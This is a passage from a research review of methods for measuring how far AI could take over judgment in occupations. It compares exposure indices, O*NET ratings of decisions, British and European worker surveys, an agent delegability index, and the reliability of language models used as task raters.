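To replace the 2023 scores, Mouchel and colleagues built an index that researchers can recalculate as AI changes. Seven openly available AI models rated all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O*NET. The new rubric keeps the 50% rule but assumes a 2026 system that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software with the worker's permission. The models also received relevant news and research passages for each task, six O*NET ratings of working conditions, and instructions to break the task into parts before labelling it.

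Mouchel and colleagues then varied the choices built into the index and counted the workers in occupations scoring above 0.5. The count changed most when they varied the credit given to E2 and E3 tasks, where AI would need extra software or the ability to handle images. Eloundou and colleagues had given these tasks half credit.

| Credit for E2 and E3 tasks | 2023 labels (millions of workers) | 2026 index | 2026 index fitted to Claude use |
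|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The 2023 labels can give between 5.5 million and 74.1 million exposed workers. The 2026 index counts two and a half times as many exposed workers as the 2023 labels if extra software gets no credit, and a third fewer if it gets full credit. Most of the newer models rated more tasks as ones where AI could halve the time by itself. They rated far fewer as depending on software that didn't exist yet, putting between 12% and 24% of tasks in E2 or E3, compared with 41.4% for GPT-4.

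Mouchel and colleagues argue that the right credit depends on what the index is for, so no amount of data could determine it. Someone might reasonably count software that companies have yet to build when planning retraining for the next decade, but shouldn't when describing the present.

The count at half credit also rose, from 39.0 million to 69.0 million, when the models rated tasks without the background material or the instruction to break them into parts. The last column of the table comes from a version that gives more weight to the models whose scores best match recorded use of Anthropic's Claude. In that version, 0.5% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers are in occupations scoring above 0.5, compared with 4.7% under the 2023 labels. Claude's users mostly do office work, so the lower share partly reflects who uses Claude. Some occupations' scores changed a lot, with court reporters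 falling from 0.96 to 0.21 and paralegals rising from 0.53 to 0.86.

The study doesn't establish which of these numbers is right, because no outside experts checked the labels and seven fairly small models were used to judge what larger systems can do. It gives much stronger evidence that design choices can determine the result. An index of delegated judgment would involve at least as many such choices.

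### Why the metrics disagree

Published metrics also give conflicting results. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, report that Gimbel and colleagues (2026) compared seven leading exposure metrics and found the least agreement about the most exposed occupations. This is a problem because governments and workers consult these metrics mainly to identify those occupations.

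Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga think the metrics disagree because each combines several questions into one number. They separately rate how much reasoning a task demands, what physical abilities it needs, and whether laws or professional standards restrict the use of AI. They also split up tasks such as "diagnose and repair heating systems", since diagnosis is mostly reasoning and repair is physical work. They estimate that 40.2% of working time, weighted across the economy, is within AI's reach on all three ratings. Professional standards, regulation or a need for human moral agency keep another 19.6% out of reach.

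This explanation is plausible. The half credit for E2 tasks, for example, mixes what AI can do with what companies have built around it. But asking separate questions wouldn't remove all the disagreement. Mouchel and colleagues gave their seven models the same rubric, tasks and background material, and the models' average scores still ranged from about 0.21 to 0.37.

### What exposure leaves out

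Even a perfectly reliable exposure score would not show whether a person or AI makes the decision. Loan approval can meet the 50% rule when AI summarises the files for officers who still decide, or when AI approves the loans without them. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects".

Measuring time saved can even give a higher score to the AI system that takes over less judgment. If a loan officer spends 55 minutes gathering documents and five minutes deciding on the loan, a system that only gathers the documents saves more than 90% of the time, so the task counts as exposed even though the officer still makes every decision. A system that only makes the decision saves about 8%, so the task counts as unexposed even though the officer no longer decides anything. The index from Mouchel and colleagues has the same limitation,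 because it labels each task by whichever part takes the most time. Its rubric also lists workflows that need approvals and compliance checks as examples of E2, which treats approval as something for better software to handle.

These methods also don't measure a task's stakes. Researchers can weight a task by its frequency, its pay or its importance to the job, but none of these weights shows how much the people affected, such as loan applicants, stand to lose. Eloundou and colleagues tried O*NET's importance ratings as weights and found that their results barely changed. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga plan a separate scale for the consequences of failure. For now, their only mention of high-stakes decisions is in the definition of one level of reasoning, which also requires the decision to be intellectually difficult. Tasks that they think require human moral agency make up 0.1% of weighted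 working time, so an average based on time would hardly change if AI took over all of them.

Task lists may miss some of the influence people have at work. Putka and colleagues criticise existing studies for ignoring what psychologists call contextual performance, which is behaviour such as helping colleagues that keeps an organisation working but isn't among anyone's listed tasks. They expect AI to affect this behaviour less than it affects listed tasks, so current scores may overstate AI's effect on jobs. The same omission could make the scores understate disempowerment. For example, no task statement covers an official's ability to delay an indefensible order, so no score would reflect the loss of that ability.

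Putka and colleagues propose 16 new indices for O*NET, covering knowledge, skills, tasks, contextual behaviour and whole jobs. Most would separate augmentation, in which people remain fully responsible for decisions, from automation, in which AI acts without human approval. O*NET's own data on AI would then cover decisions for the first time. However, the indices would still rate what AI could do, whether or not any employer had allowed it. The definitions also distinguish automation from augmentation by human approval, so a loan officer who signs every AI recommendation without reading it would count as augmented.

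## What do occupational databases record about decisions and their stakes?

O*NET surveys workers about how much depends on their work, which exposure scores don't measure, but only for the job as a whole and not for each task. Its *Work Context* file contains ratings of 911 occupations on 57 features of working conditions. Most of these, such as noise, are unrelated to decisions, but five come close to describing consequential judgment. One of the five, the impact of decisions, has also been used to rate the tools that AI agents use.

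The averages in the table cover 894 occupations in O*NET's May 2026 release and count each occupation equally, regardless of how many people work in it. They come from *Impact of Decisions on Co-workers or Company Results* and the pages on the other four questions on Singulariki, an independent site that compiles public data about work.

| Feature | What O*NET asks | Lowest and highest answers | Average (1–5) |
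|---|---|---|---|
| Impact of decisions | What the worker's decisions usually lead to for other people, or for the employer's image or money | No results; very important results | 3.78 |
| Frequency of decision making | How often the worker has to make decisions with such effects | Never; every day | 3.79 |
| Freedom to make decisions | How much the worker can decide without supervision | No freedom; a lot of freedom | 4.09 |
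| Consequence of error | How serious a mistake would usually be if it were hard to correct | Not serious at all; extremely serious | 3.03 |
| Responsibility for others' results | How far the worker answers for what other workers achieve | No responsibility; very high responsibility | 3.30 |

The freedom question covers discretion and the impact question covers effects, but none of the five questions covers another element of consequential judgment, the authority to make a choice final. The impact question also covers only usual results, so a manager who approves routine orders all year and closes a factory once a decade has to describe both kinds of decision with one answer.

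The remaining questions are less direct. On the question in Singulariki's *Frequency of Decision Making*, a judge who rules on one custody case a week would rate lower than a shop assistant who handles refunds every day. Of the five questions, only the one in Singulariki's *Consequence of Error* touches on whether people can undo the damage from a mistake, but a payroll clerk with no discretion might still give a high answer. The question in Singulariki's *Work Outcomes and Results of Other Workers* assumes that the other workers are people, so a bookkeeper who used to supervise five colleagues and now reviews the work of fifty AI agents could truthfully report less responsibility.

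O*NET also has workers rate an activity called "Making Decisions and Solving Problems". They rate its importance from 1 to 5 and the level their job requires from 0 to 7, according to O*NET's list of scales. Earlier questionnaires marked points on the level scale with examples, from choosing the meals for a cafeteria to making the final decision on a company's five-year plan. Examples like these give workers in different jobs a common standard, which the impact question lacks.

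The drawback is that the activity combines decisions with problem-solving. A mechanic who traces a rattle is solving a problem, but little may depend on the answer. Importance ratings are an even weaker guide to stakes. O*NET's page *Chief Sustainability Officers* converts importance to a 0–100 scale, on which the activity scores 91 and getting information scores 95.

### Judges, writers and bicycle repairers

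Impact and freedom together can separate jobs that either rating alone would confuse. The freedom ratings below are from Singulariki's *Freedom to Make Decisions*.

| Occupation | Impact of decisions | Freedom to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Judges and magistrates | 4.89 | 4.99 |
| Chief executives | 4.75 | 4.95 |
| Poets, lyricists and creative writers | 2.27 | 4.6 |
| Dishwashers | 2.31 | 2.69 |

Creative writers have nearly as much freedom as judges, but they report that their decisions have about as little impact as dishwashers' do. This is roughly what one would expect from the definition of consequential judgment, which suggests that the questions measure something real.

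Other results are stranger. Bicycle repairers rate the impact of their decisions at 4.79, slightly above chief executives. Software developers rate theirs at 2.55, about the same as maids and housekeeping cleaners, although their code may determine who gets a loan. The repairers' high rating is reasonable, since a badly fitted brake can kill someone. But the question doesn't specify a point of comparison. A repairer may think of the individual customer, while a developer may think of a large company in which any one person's choices seem minor.

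The freedom rating has a similar problem, since carpet installers and psychiatrists both score 4.87. An installer may well work all day unsupervised, but decides how to lay a carpet, while a psychiatrist may decide whether to keep someone in hospital against their will.

The ratings also bunch near the top of the scale. Singulariki counts a feature as present in an occupation if its rating is at least 3, the middle of the scale. Freedom to decide meets that cut-off in 876 of the 894 occupations, and impact meets it in 832. An index that used the same cut-off to identify jobs involving judgment would include almost every job. Ranking occupations would spread them out, but it would turn tiny differences in ratings into large differences in rank. The bunching matters less for detecting a loss of discretion over time, because ratings near the top have plenty of room to fall.

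### Who answers, and how many

O*NET samples employers from a list of roughly 18 million American workplaces, then samples their employees. Each employee receives one of three questionnaires at random, along with a list of tasks for their occupation (O*NET, 2024). The five questions about decisions are on the working conditions questionnaire, and the activity "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" is on another, so no sampled employee rates both. O*NET publishes figures only for whole occupations, so outside researchers can't check whether, for example, the loan officers with the most freedom are also the ones whose decisions matter most.

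O*NET's samples are small. It aims for 20 people per questionnaire in each occupation and publishes the results once it has 15 usable replies. With 15 to 25 respondents, the 95% confidence interval on a five-point question typically extends 0.6 points either side of the average, and for one rating in twenty it extends at least 1.1 points. The 2.58-point gap between judges and dishwashers on impact is much too large to be chance, but the bicycle repairers' 0.04-point lead over chief executives is too small to distinguish from it.

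O*NET also weights replies to match the occupation's workforce, so some people's answers count for more than others'. Even after its final checks, one person can carry up to 30% of the weight in an occupation. If a person with 30% of the weight had answered 3 instead of 5, the occupation's average would be 0.6 lower.

For about a quarter of occupations, mostly small, new or hard to reach, O*NET has replaced its main survey with a survey of experts who have at least five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor. It expects this share to reach as much as 40% by February 2027, because fewer employers and employees now take part in the main survey. Supervisors may rate their staff's freedom higher or lower than the staff would, so a change in an occupation's rating could reflect a change in who answered rather than a change in the work.

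Between 2001 and 2022, 68% of eligible workplaces and 63% of sampled employees responded to O*NET's surveys. In 2020–2022 the rates were 39% and 48%, for a combined response rate of about 19%. O*NET corrects for differences in response by industry, region, workplace size and several other characteristics, but not by whether a workplace uses AI. If companies reorganising around AI are less willing to respond, the correction would not fix that.

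### Could these ratings show a change from year to year?

O*NET adds new survey answers only once a year. The schedule in its *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* shows about 100 occupations updated in most years since 2005, and 78 in August 2025. The August 2026 release had new ratings of working conditions for 177 occupations, according to O*NET's release notes. Updating all 911 occupations would take about five years at that pace, compared with nine at the older one.

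An average for the whole economy therefore combines answers from many years, some from before ChatGPT existed. The file gives each rating's date, source and sample size, so researchers can see how old it is. By the time of the clearance schedule, 776 occupations had been surveyed more than once, so researchers can often compare an occupation with its own past ratings.

A change in a single occupation would have to be large to be detected with confidence. If two surveys of the same occupation each have a margin of error of 0.6, the margin on the difference between them is about 0.85. If loan officers' freedom to decide fell from 4.2 to 3.6 between surveys, that would be a large drop on a scale where few occupations score below 3, but it couldn't be distinguished from chance using O*NET's figures.

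Averaging the changes across 177 occupations would reduce the margin of error to only about 0.06 if the errors were independent. Researchers could then use O*NET to detect a modest, widespread loss of discretion, though not to tell which occupations had lost the most. But O*NET surveys occupations in groups of about 30 to 50 that share industries, so that it can find carpenters and plumbers at the same companies. Each year's batch is therefore not a cross-section of the economy. If a year with many construction trades were followed by a year with many office jobs, discretion would appear to change unless researchers compared each occupation only with itself.

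O*NET's questions may change soon. In September 2026 it announced a plan to expand its features of working conditions from 57 to 81, with additions such as remote work and electronic monitoring of performance. It listed no additions about who makes decisions. The plan also recommends new definitions, which could make the data hard to compare with earlier years, and prepares for AI-assisted data collection. O*NET already used AI and experts to update its ratings of work styles in December 2025. If it did the same for freedom to decide, the ratings might reflect what had been written about an occupation and miss a loss of discretion that workers had noticed but nobody had yet written about.

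### What the ratings can't show

These ratings apply to whole occupations, whereas exposure is scored for each task. O*NET's task list for judges includes both sentencing defendants and performing wedding ceremonies. An index that multiplied each task's exposure by the occupation's impact rating would give both tasks the same stakes, 4.89. If the two tasks had equal weight, the index would rise by the same amount whether AI took over the weddings or the sentencing.

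A single rating also applies to very different jobs. Putka and colleagues note that O*NET's 900-odd occupations cover more than 57,000 jobs. O*NET averages answers within each occupation, so its rating for loan officers may combine answers from one whose bank has automated its lending and one whose credit union still discusses every application.

None of the questions covers whether a person or a machine decides. The closest one is about how automated the job is, which workers also rate on a five-point scale. A factory worker beside a packing machine and a claims handler whose software settles most claims could both give a high rating. The impact question wouldn't distinguish them either. If a loan officer starts signing whatever an AI system recommends, the loans matter as much as before, so the officer could still report very important results.

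Ratings could even rise as judgment passes to AI, because O*NET surveys only people who still have the job. Suppose a bank has 100 loan officers. Eighty approve standard loans and rate their freedom at 4, and twenty handle unusual cases and rate theirs at 5, so the average is 4.2. If AI takes over the standard loans and the eighty officers leave, the average rises to 5. The bank's officers would appear to have gained freedom, although AI had replaced most of them. Anyone using these ratings would therefore also need to look at the number of workers.

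For these reasons, the decision ratings are more useful as a rough description of how much judgment workers in each occupation exercised before AI than as a measure of how that is changing. They can help identify occupations worth examining closely, especially those that score high on both impact and freedom, but they can't show that any particular decision has passed from a person to AI.

### Can European and international classifications do better?

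Outside the United States, the usual starting point is the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), which the International Labour Organization maintains so that countries can compare their statistics. Its current version sorts jobs into 436 detailed groups and describes typical tasks for each. It defines the highest of its four skill levels as work that involves complex problem-solving, decision-making and creativity. The skill level is a very coarse indicator of judgment, and it is based on what the work requires, not on a survey of how much freedom workers have.

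ESCO, the European Commission's more detailed classification, divides ISCO's groups into about 3,000 occupations and links them to nearly 14,000 skills and areas of knowledge. Some of these skills are about decisions, such as making independent operating decisions, so ESCO could help researchers find European occupations that involve decisions. It labels each skill as essential or optional for an occupation, but doesn't record how often people use it. It also has no equivalent of O*NET's ratings of the impact of decisions and the freedom to make them.

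Researchers therefore often apply American ratings to other countries using a crosswalk, a table that matches the occupations in one classification to those in another. The matches are often imperfect. ISCO, for example, puts technical writers and poets in the same group, "authors and related writers". O*NET rates the impact of technical writers' decisions at 3.4 and that of poets and other creative writers at 2.27, so a simple average gives the ISCO group a rating of about 2.8. The correct average, weighted by employment, would be about 3.3 in a country with nine technical writers for every creative writer and about 2.4 in a country with the reverse proportions, even if the jobs were the same in both.

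Better weights would remove some of this error, but a crosswalk also assumes that the same job involves the same discretion everywhere. American and German bank staff may work under different laws, management habits and union agreements. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*, point out that exposure measures built with crosswalks still reflect the American occupational structure. This is probably a bigger problem for measuring discretion than for measuring exposure, because what employers let their staff decide varies more between countries than what AI can do.

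### Asking workers directly about discretion

Henseke and colleagues avoid the crosswalk by using the Skills and Employment Survey, a representative survey of people in paid work in Britain, run about every five years since the mid-1980s. Since 1997, respondents have rated how important a consistent set of activities is in their own job. The most recent round, in 2023–24, covered up to 44 activities and almost 5,800 people. The researchers had language models rate how far AI could speed up each activity in each of 25 broad occupational groups, then combined these scores with each person's own answers. Two people in the same occupation can therefore have different exposure, whereas O*NET's averages give them the same exposure.

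The survey also separates activities that O*NET combines. On a scale from 0 to 1, analysing problems had an average importance of 0.73. Management, which includes making strategic decisions as well as coaching and motivating staff, averaged only 0.26. Most workers solve problems, but strategic decisions are an important part of far fewer workers' jobs, so O*NET's combined rating probably reflects problem-solving more than strategic decision-making.

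Individual answers also show why an average has moved. Henseke and colleagues found that exposure to AI in Britain had risen since 2017, mainly because more people worked in exposed occupations rather than because tasks within occupations had changed. Discretion needs the same analysis, because if a country employs fewer dishwashers and more managers, its average discretion may rise even while managers are losing some of theirs.

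The British survey also asks people how much influence they personally have over how hard they work, which tasks they do, how they do them and to what standard. These questions measure discretion more directly than the survey's list of activities does, but they leave out stakes. They have been asked for long enough to show a trend. In 2004 Duncan Gallie, Alan Felstead and Francis Green reported that discretion had fallen markedly in Britain during the 1990s, even though jobs were demanding more skill. That decline came long before generative AI, so a fall today wouldn't by itself show that AI had taken over decisions.

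The European Working Conditions Survey has asked comparable questions across many countries since the early 1990s. Eurofound, the EU agency that runs it, asks workers whether they can choose or change the order of their tasks, their methods and their speed. A delivery driver who follows a route planned by an AI system should answer differently from one who plans their own. But a judge who relies heavily on an AI recommendation might answer the same as one who doesn't, because the judge still controls the order and pace of the work. Comparisons over time also need care, because the 2021 edition replaced face-to-face interviews with telephone calls during the pandemic.

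Neither survey follows the same workers from one round to the next, and both miss people whose jobs have disappeared. But respondents in the 2023–24 British round reported whether they used AI at work, so researchers can compare the discretion of users and non-users within an occupation, which they can't do with O*NET's published averages. They would need to repeat the comparison over several rounds, because people who already had more discretion may have started using AI sooner.

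## Can task descriptions be scored for how much judgment an AI could take over?

Surveys can show that workers have less discretion than they used to, but not which tasks they lost it in. Exposure scores cover every task, but they measure time saved. In 2026, several researchers had language models read O*NET's task descriptions and rate features more closely related to judgment, such as how much of a task a person could hand over and whether it consists of producing work or judging it.

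### The Agent Delegability Index

In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two language models rate all 18,796 O*NET task statements for delegability, which is how much of a task an AI agent could carry out by itself, whether or not anyone lets it. They published the results that October as the Agent Delegability Index.

The models had to assume the AI agents publicly available that month, which can run code, browse the web, operate a computer and work for hours on one job, but have no body. For each task they chose one of four levels:

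- L0: an agent can't do or noticeably speed up any substantial part of the task.
- L1: a person does the task, with AI helping at each step.
- L2: an agent can carry out substantial parts from start to finish, but a person still has to do at least one essential step, or review and correct the work.
- L3: an agent can complete the whole task as well as a competent worker, and the person only assigns it and accepts the result.

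The models also recorded whether any of four barriers applied. A physical barrier means the task requires someone to be present or handle objects. An accountability barrier means law, a licence or liability requires a person to do or sign the work. A trust barrier means the task depends on in-person care or persuasion. An access barrier means the task depends on systems, data or places an agent wouldn't normally reach.

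The two models disagreed on about a third of tasks, and for those the index uses the lower level. An occupation's score is a weighted average, calculated as for exposure, in which a task at L2 or L3 counts as 1 and any other task counts as 0. Each task's weight is proportional to its importance (from 1 to 5 on O*NET's scale) multiplied by its frequency (from 1 for yearly or less to 7 for hourly or more). A stricter version counts only tasks at L3 as 1.

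The table works this out for the loan officer with four tasks, again with invented ratings.

| Task | Importance | Frequency | Weight | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet applicants and collect information | 4 | 6 | 30% | L1 |
| Compute payment schedules | 4 | 5 | 25% | L3 |
| Approve loans within set limits | 5 | 5 | 32% | L2 |
| Set credit policy | 5 | 2 | 13% | L1 |

This officer scores 57% at L2 or above and 25% at L3. The weights don't measure time, although Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño describe such results as shares of task time. An hourly task counts seven times as much as an equally important yearly one, even though workers do it about 2,000 times as often. This distortion is helpful for measuring judgment, because setting credit policy makes up 13% of the invented job, compared with 0.3% if the weights were based on how many times a year workers do each task.

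L2 has the same weakness as exposure scores, because it covers both an agent that only gathers an applicant's documents and one that makes the decision for an officer to review. Nearly half of O*NET's tasks (47.6%) are at L2, and for those tasks the index doesn't show whether AI could take over the judgment or only the work around it.

### What managers could delegate

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño weight occupations by employment in 146 countries and estimate that 35.2% of the world's task time is at least partly delegable and 2.5% is fully delegable. The share at L2 or above is 22.5% in low-income countries and 48.7% in high-income ones, because poorer countries employ more of their workers in farming, crafts and manual labour. Every country gets the same occupational scores, based on American job descriptions, so the comparison reflects which jobs people have and can't show whether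 managers in Kenya could delegate more or less than managers in Sweden.

| Occupations | Work at L2 or above | Work with an accountability barrier | Work with a trust barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 81.8% | 35.5% | 51.6% |
| Professionals | 69.9% | 44.8% | 50.2% |
| Clerical support workers | 78.3% | 10.8% | 18.0% |

Managers have the highest share at L2 or above of any major group, but almost none at L3, where clerical workers have by far the largest share. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño conclude that the models leave managers' decisions with a human.

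This may mean that AI can't yet take over managers' judgment, or only that the models scored the tasks as if a person ought to decide. They were told to choose a level by what is technically possible and to record legal obstacles separately. But Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño say that a radiology report stays at L1 or L2 because a licensed radiologist has to read the images and sign. If the models scored tasks in the same way, the levels partly reflect who is supposed to decide.

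A comparison with human raters supports this suspicion. A group led by Jiménez Londoño rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers and put 50 at L3. The index puts 42 of those at L2. The human and model ratings mostly agreed that an agent could do the work, but differed on whether a person still had to check it. The estimate of 2.5% could therefore be much too low, and it depends on a view about oversight as well as on what AI can do.

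Full delegation also depends on how O*NET divides up work. It is most likely for tasks that the models estimate would take a person about 12 minutes. Longer tasks tend to include several steps, and a single step that needs a person keeps the whole task at L2. If O*NET split its longer task statements in two, the share at L3 would probably rise even though neither AI nor the work had changed.

The barriers may be more useful than the levels for finding judgment. In an L2 task with an accountability barrier, an agent could do much of the work, but a person still has to answer for it. Human approval could easily become nominal in such tasks, so they would be a sensible place to start looking. Access barriers are the most common kind in office work and affect 74.0% of managers' work, but employers can remove many of them by giving the agent a login.

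### Why the index ranks occupations much as exposure does

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño registered their predictions before the main round of ratings. They expected an occupation's delegability to correlate with Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score at between 0.40 and 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also wrote in advance that a correlation above 0.80 would mean the index added little. The actual correlation was 0.93. The correlation with the ability-based scores of Felten, Raj and Seamans was 0.89, also above the limit.

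The likely explanation is that both kinds of score mainly separate desk work from manual work. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga found that a single rule, whether a task requires any contact with the physical world, reproduced 81% of GPT-4's decisions about which tasks were exposed. Adding their ratings of reasoning and regulation did not improve the match. Judges and data entry clerks both work mostly with documents, so either kind of score will place both far above bricklayers. The difference between a judge and a clerk matters much more for influence, but it accounts for little of the variation across all occupations.

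Occupations with the same overall score can differ in their levels. Payroll clerks and contact-centre salespeople both have 100% of their work at L2 or above, but the share at L3 is 16.1% for the clerks and 43.1% for the salespeople. Exposure scores don't show this difference or why a task stays with a person, so the levels and barriers add some information, even though the ranking adds almost none.

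### Scoring execution and evaluation

Gan used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, to score 19,265 task statements from a 2021 release of O*NET on a scale from 0 for pure evaluation to 100 for pure execution. In a separate run, the model scored how well current AI could do each task. Gan didn't give the model the occupation each task belonged to.

| Task | Execution (0–100) | AI capability (0–100) |
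|---|---|---|
| Compute payment schedules | 95 | 95 |
| Clean shelves, counters and tables | 100 | 2 |
| Check completed work for spelling, grammar and format | 10 | 90 |
| Review manuscripts for publication | 5 | 82 |
| Observe nurses and visit patients to ensure proper care | 10 | 5 |

Checking spelling and reviewing manuscripts get nearly the same execution score, although a proofreader mostly applies rules and a reviewer may determine whether a book is published. A low score is therefore only a reason to look more closely at a task.

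Among 400 white-collar occupations, AI tends to be somewhat more capable in those that involve more evaluation (execution and AI capability correlate at −0.35). For example, financial examiners, insurance underwriters and credit analysts do a lot of evaluation, and AI capability in their occupations is high. This fits poorly with the expectation that AI will produce the work and leave people to judge it. The capability scores disregard licensing and accountability, so a high score doesn't mean that an insurer could legally let AI do all its underwriting.

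To check the execution scores, Gan had four people independently score a random sample of 200 tasks. The model's scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of the four people's scores. The people agreed much less with each other. The average correlation between pairs was 0.52, and two people's scores for the same task differed by 24 points on average. Gan then left out one person at a time and compared how well that person's scores and the model's scores predicted the average of the other three. The model's scores were the better predictor in all four cases.

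The model is thus a reasonable substitute for a small panel of people, but there may be no correct score for an individual task. Averaging over an occupation's two dozen or so tasks should remove much of the noise, though that doesn't help with questions about one particular decision, such as who sets a bank's credit policy.

O*NET's own surveys also cover evaluation, such as how much a job involves judging quality or checking information against standards. Gan combined several of these ratings and tested how well they and the execution scores predicted employment growth in white-collar occupations between 2019 and 2025. With other factors held constant, the O*NET ratings explained an additional 5.8% of the variation and the execution scores an additional 1.1%. But the execution scores apply to individual tasks, so researchers can match them with AI's capability at the same task.

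### Employment before and after 2022

Gan also looked for a change in employment after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. White-collar occupations with more execution have grown more slowly since 2012. For each additional 10 percentage points of execution share, annual growth was about 0.9 points lower in 2012–2016, 1.4 in 2016–2019, 1.0 in 2019–2022 and 1.4 in 2022–2025. Gan found no break in this pattern after 2022, but could reliably detect only a change of at least about 0.9 points a year, so the growth gap could still have widened modestly.

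Most of this pattern comes from differences between broad families of occupations, such as office support and healthcare. When Gan compared occupations within the same family, the 2019–2025 relationship was about four-fifths smaller and no longer distinguishable from zero. Comparing the same occupation across industries gave only weak evidence that execution-heavy jobs had shrunk faster where more firms already used AI.

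These results make employment figures a poor indicator of lost judgment. Growth in execution-heavy work slowed long before generative AI. Employment figures also don't change when a credit analyst keeps the job but starts signing whatever an AI system recommends.

### Scoring discretion and consequences separately

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's separate ratings, published through George Washington University in March 2026, come closer to measuring discretion. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rated each task on five-level scales for cognitive complexity, deployment difficulty (the task's physical demands) and regulation.

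The complexity scale depends on whether someone could write a manual for the task. At C0, the task is so obvious that nobody needs one. At C1, a manual could specify the whole procedure. At C2, it could only offer guidelines, because the worker has to weigh trade-offs and two workers might produce different but equally valid results. At C3, only a specialist could do the task, and at C4, the worker creates a method or theory for others to use.

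The step from C1 to C2 closely matches the difference between following rules and having discretion. By this definition, 49.1% of American working time involves discretion, and 27.9% is spent on C2 tasks that are purely digital. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga judge that the AI systems of early 2026 could already help substantially with C2 tasks. If they are right, a task's need for discretion does not generally prevent AI from helping with it.

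This step was also the main source of disagreement on the complexity scale. In the first round, the models' ratings were split between C1 and C2 for 18% of all tasks. That doesn't trouble Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, since AI can help with both, but it would be a serious problem for an index of judgment because it leaves open whether almost a fifth of tasks involve any discretion. In a second round, each model was given the others' reasoning, which resolved most of the splits but meant the ratings were no longer independent.

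The regulation scale is less informative about who decides, because the models considered whether a rule prevents a licensed professional from using AI to help. A doctor who relies on AI to read a scan still counts as the one making the diagnosis.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga also tested a scale for the consequences of failure, from trivially recoverable to catastrophic or irreversible. All three models gave the same rating to 51.5% of tasks at first, and to 86.7% after comparing their reasoning. Across 22 groups of occupations, the share of tasks at the highest level correlated at 0.45 with the rate of fatal injuries at work. This is a weak test of the scale, because the injury statistics count workers who die, and a nurse's mistake is more likely to kill a patient.

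They dropped the scale for three reasons. High stakes can speed up AI adoption as well as slow it down, since withholding a system that makes fewer fatal errors would be hard to justify. The ratings also mixed up how likely a failure is with how bad it would be. And adoption depends heavily on the cost of checking the work, and that cost changes over time.

An index of judgment doesn't need to predict adoption, so only the confusion between likelihood and severity would matter much for it. Scales for complexity and consequences could together cover discretion and stakes for every task, but neither would show whether the worker has the authority to make the final decision. A scale based on failure would also miss some important choices. If a council has to close one of two good schools, neither choice may be a mistake in the usual sense, but the decision will still affect hundreds of families.

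### Rating judgment directly

Researchers can also ask a model directly how much judgment a task requires. In the supplement to *Digitised workflows and a workforce segment overlooked by conventional AI exposure measures* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini scored every O*NET task from 0 to 5 for judgment and accountability, and for four other features, such as how digital the task is. The other four scores mostly rose and fell together, while the judgment score varied separately, so it probably contains information that the others lack.

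The judgment score was also the least stable. When the researchers reworded the instructions and rescored 100 tasks, the old and new judgment scores correlated at only 0.58, compared with 0.91 for scores of how physical a task is. They left judgment out of their headline measure. Some results are also strange. Slaughterers and meat packers, for example, scored slightly higher on judgment than data scientists. The instructions may partly explain these problems, because they combined subjective judgment, ethical decisions and legally accountable sign-off in one score.

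A fixed rule at least gives the same answer every time. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* uses keywords to estimate how much of an occupation's workflow an agent could cover. Words such as "certify" or "prescribe" are treated as signs of accountability and lower a task's score by 30%, while a phrase such as "judgment call" lowers it by 20%. The rule treats a technologist who uses software to assign patients to "diagnosis-related groups" as making a diagnosis. A sentence about sending someone to prison may contain none of the keywords, and judges rank among the most exposed of the study's 236 occupations. The paper acknowledges that its keywords miss features that a task description only implies.

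### Language models as raters

The Agent Delegability Index gives the clearest evidence of how much the scores depend on which model assigns them. Its primary rater, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, puts 35.3% of the world's task time at L2 or above, while its other rater, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, puts 51.4% there. The index takes the lower level whenever the two disagree, so its published figure of 35.2% is close to Sonnet's.

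Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño give a 95% confidence interval of 33.9% to 36.7%, but it only reflects uncertainty from the selection of tasks. Choosing a different rater changes the result by 16 points. With Sonnet still as the rater, replacing all of O*NET's tasks with skills from the European classification ESCO changes it by less than three points.

When the researchers repeated 100 ratings, Sonnet gave the same level for 95% of the tasks and Haiku for 87%. Repeating the ratings with one model would therefore make them seem more precise than they are.

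The instructions given to the model can matter just as much. For the main ratings, the researchers told Sonnet that it was an expert rater of occupational tasks. They then rerated a sample of 1,500 tasks with the default instructions of Anthropic's coding tool, which tell the model that it is an agent with tools. The share of tasks that Sonnet rated L2 or above rose from 37.6% to 56.8%, although the tasks and the technology under assessment were the same. Haiku's share hardly changed, from 54.9% to 56.2%. Sonnet's agreement with the human raters fell from 0.85 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The original instructions were therefore probably better.

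Small choices, such as how tasks are grouped into requests, can also affect the scores. In a pilot, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño got noticeably different levels when they submitted 25 tasks at once instead of one at a time, so they used a separate request for each task. Gan used batches of 25 but found that grouping tasks from the same occupation had a small effect on the scores.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga warn that language models tend to rate tasks as more difficult if they belong to a prestigious occupation, even when a surgeon is dictating notes or a lawyer is filling in a standard form. Gan avoided this by hiding job titles, but without them a model can't distinguish approving a holiday request from approving a drug trial. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga kept the titles and added explicit warnings about prestige to their instructions. This seems better suited to measuring judgment,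 provided someone tests whether the warnings work.

All this makes it difficult to track change. Suppose researchers rerate the tasks in 2027 with a newer model, and the share at L2 or above rises by 10 points. AI may have improved, or the new model may give higher ratings to the same tasks. To find out, the researchers would need both models to rate the same tasks with the same instructions and the same assumptions about technology, which is possible only while the old model is still available.

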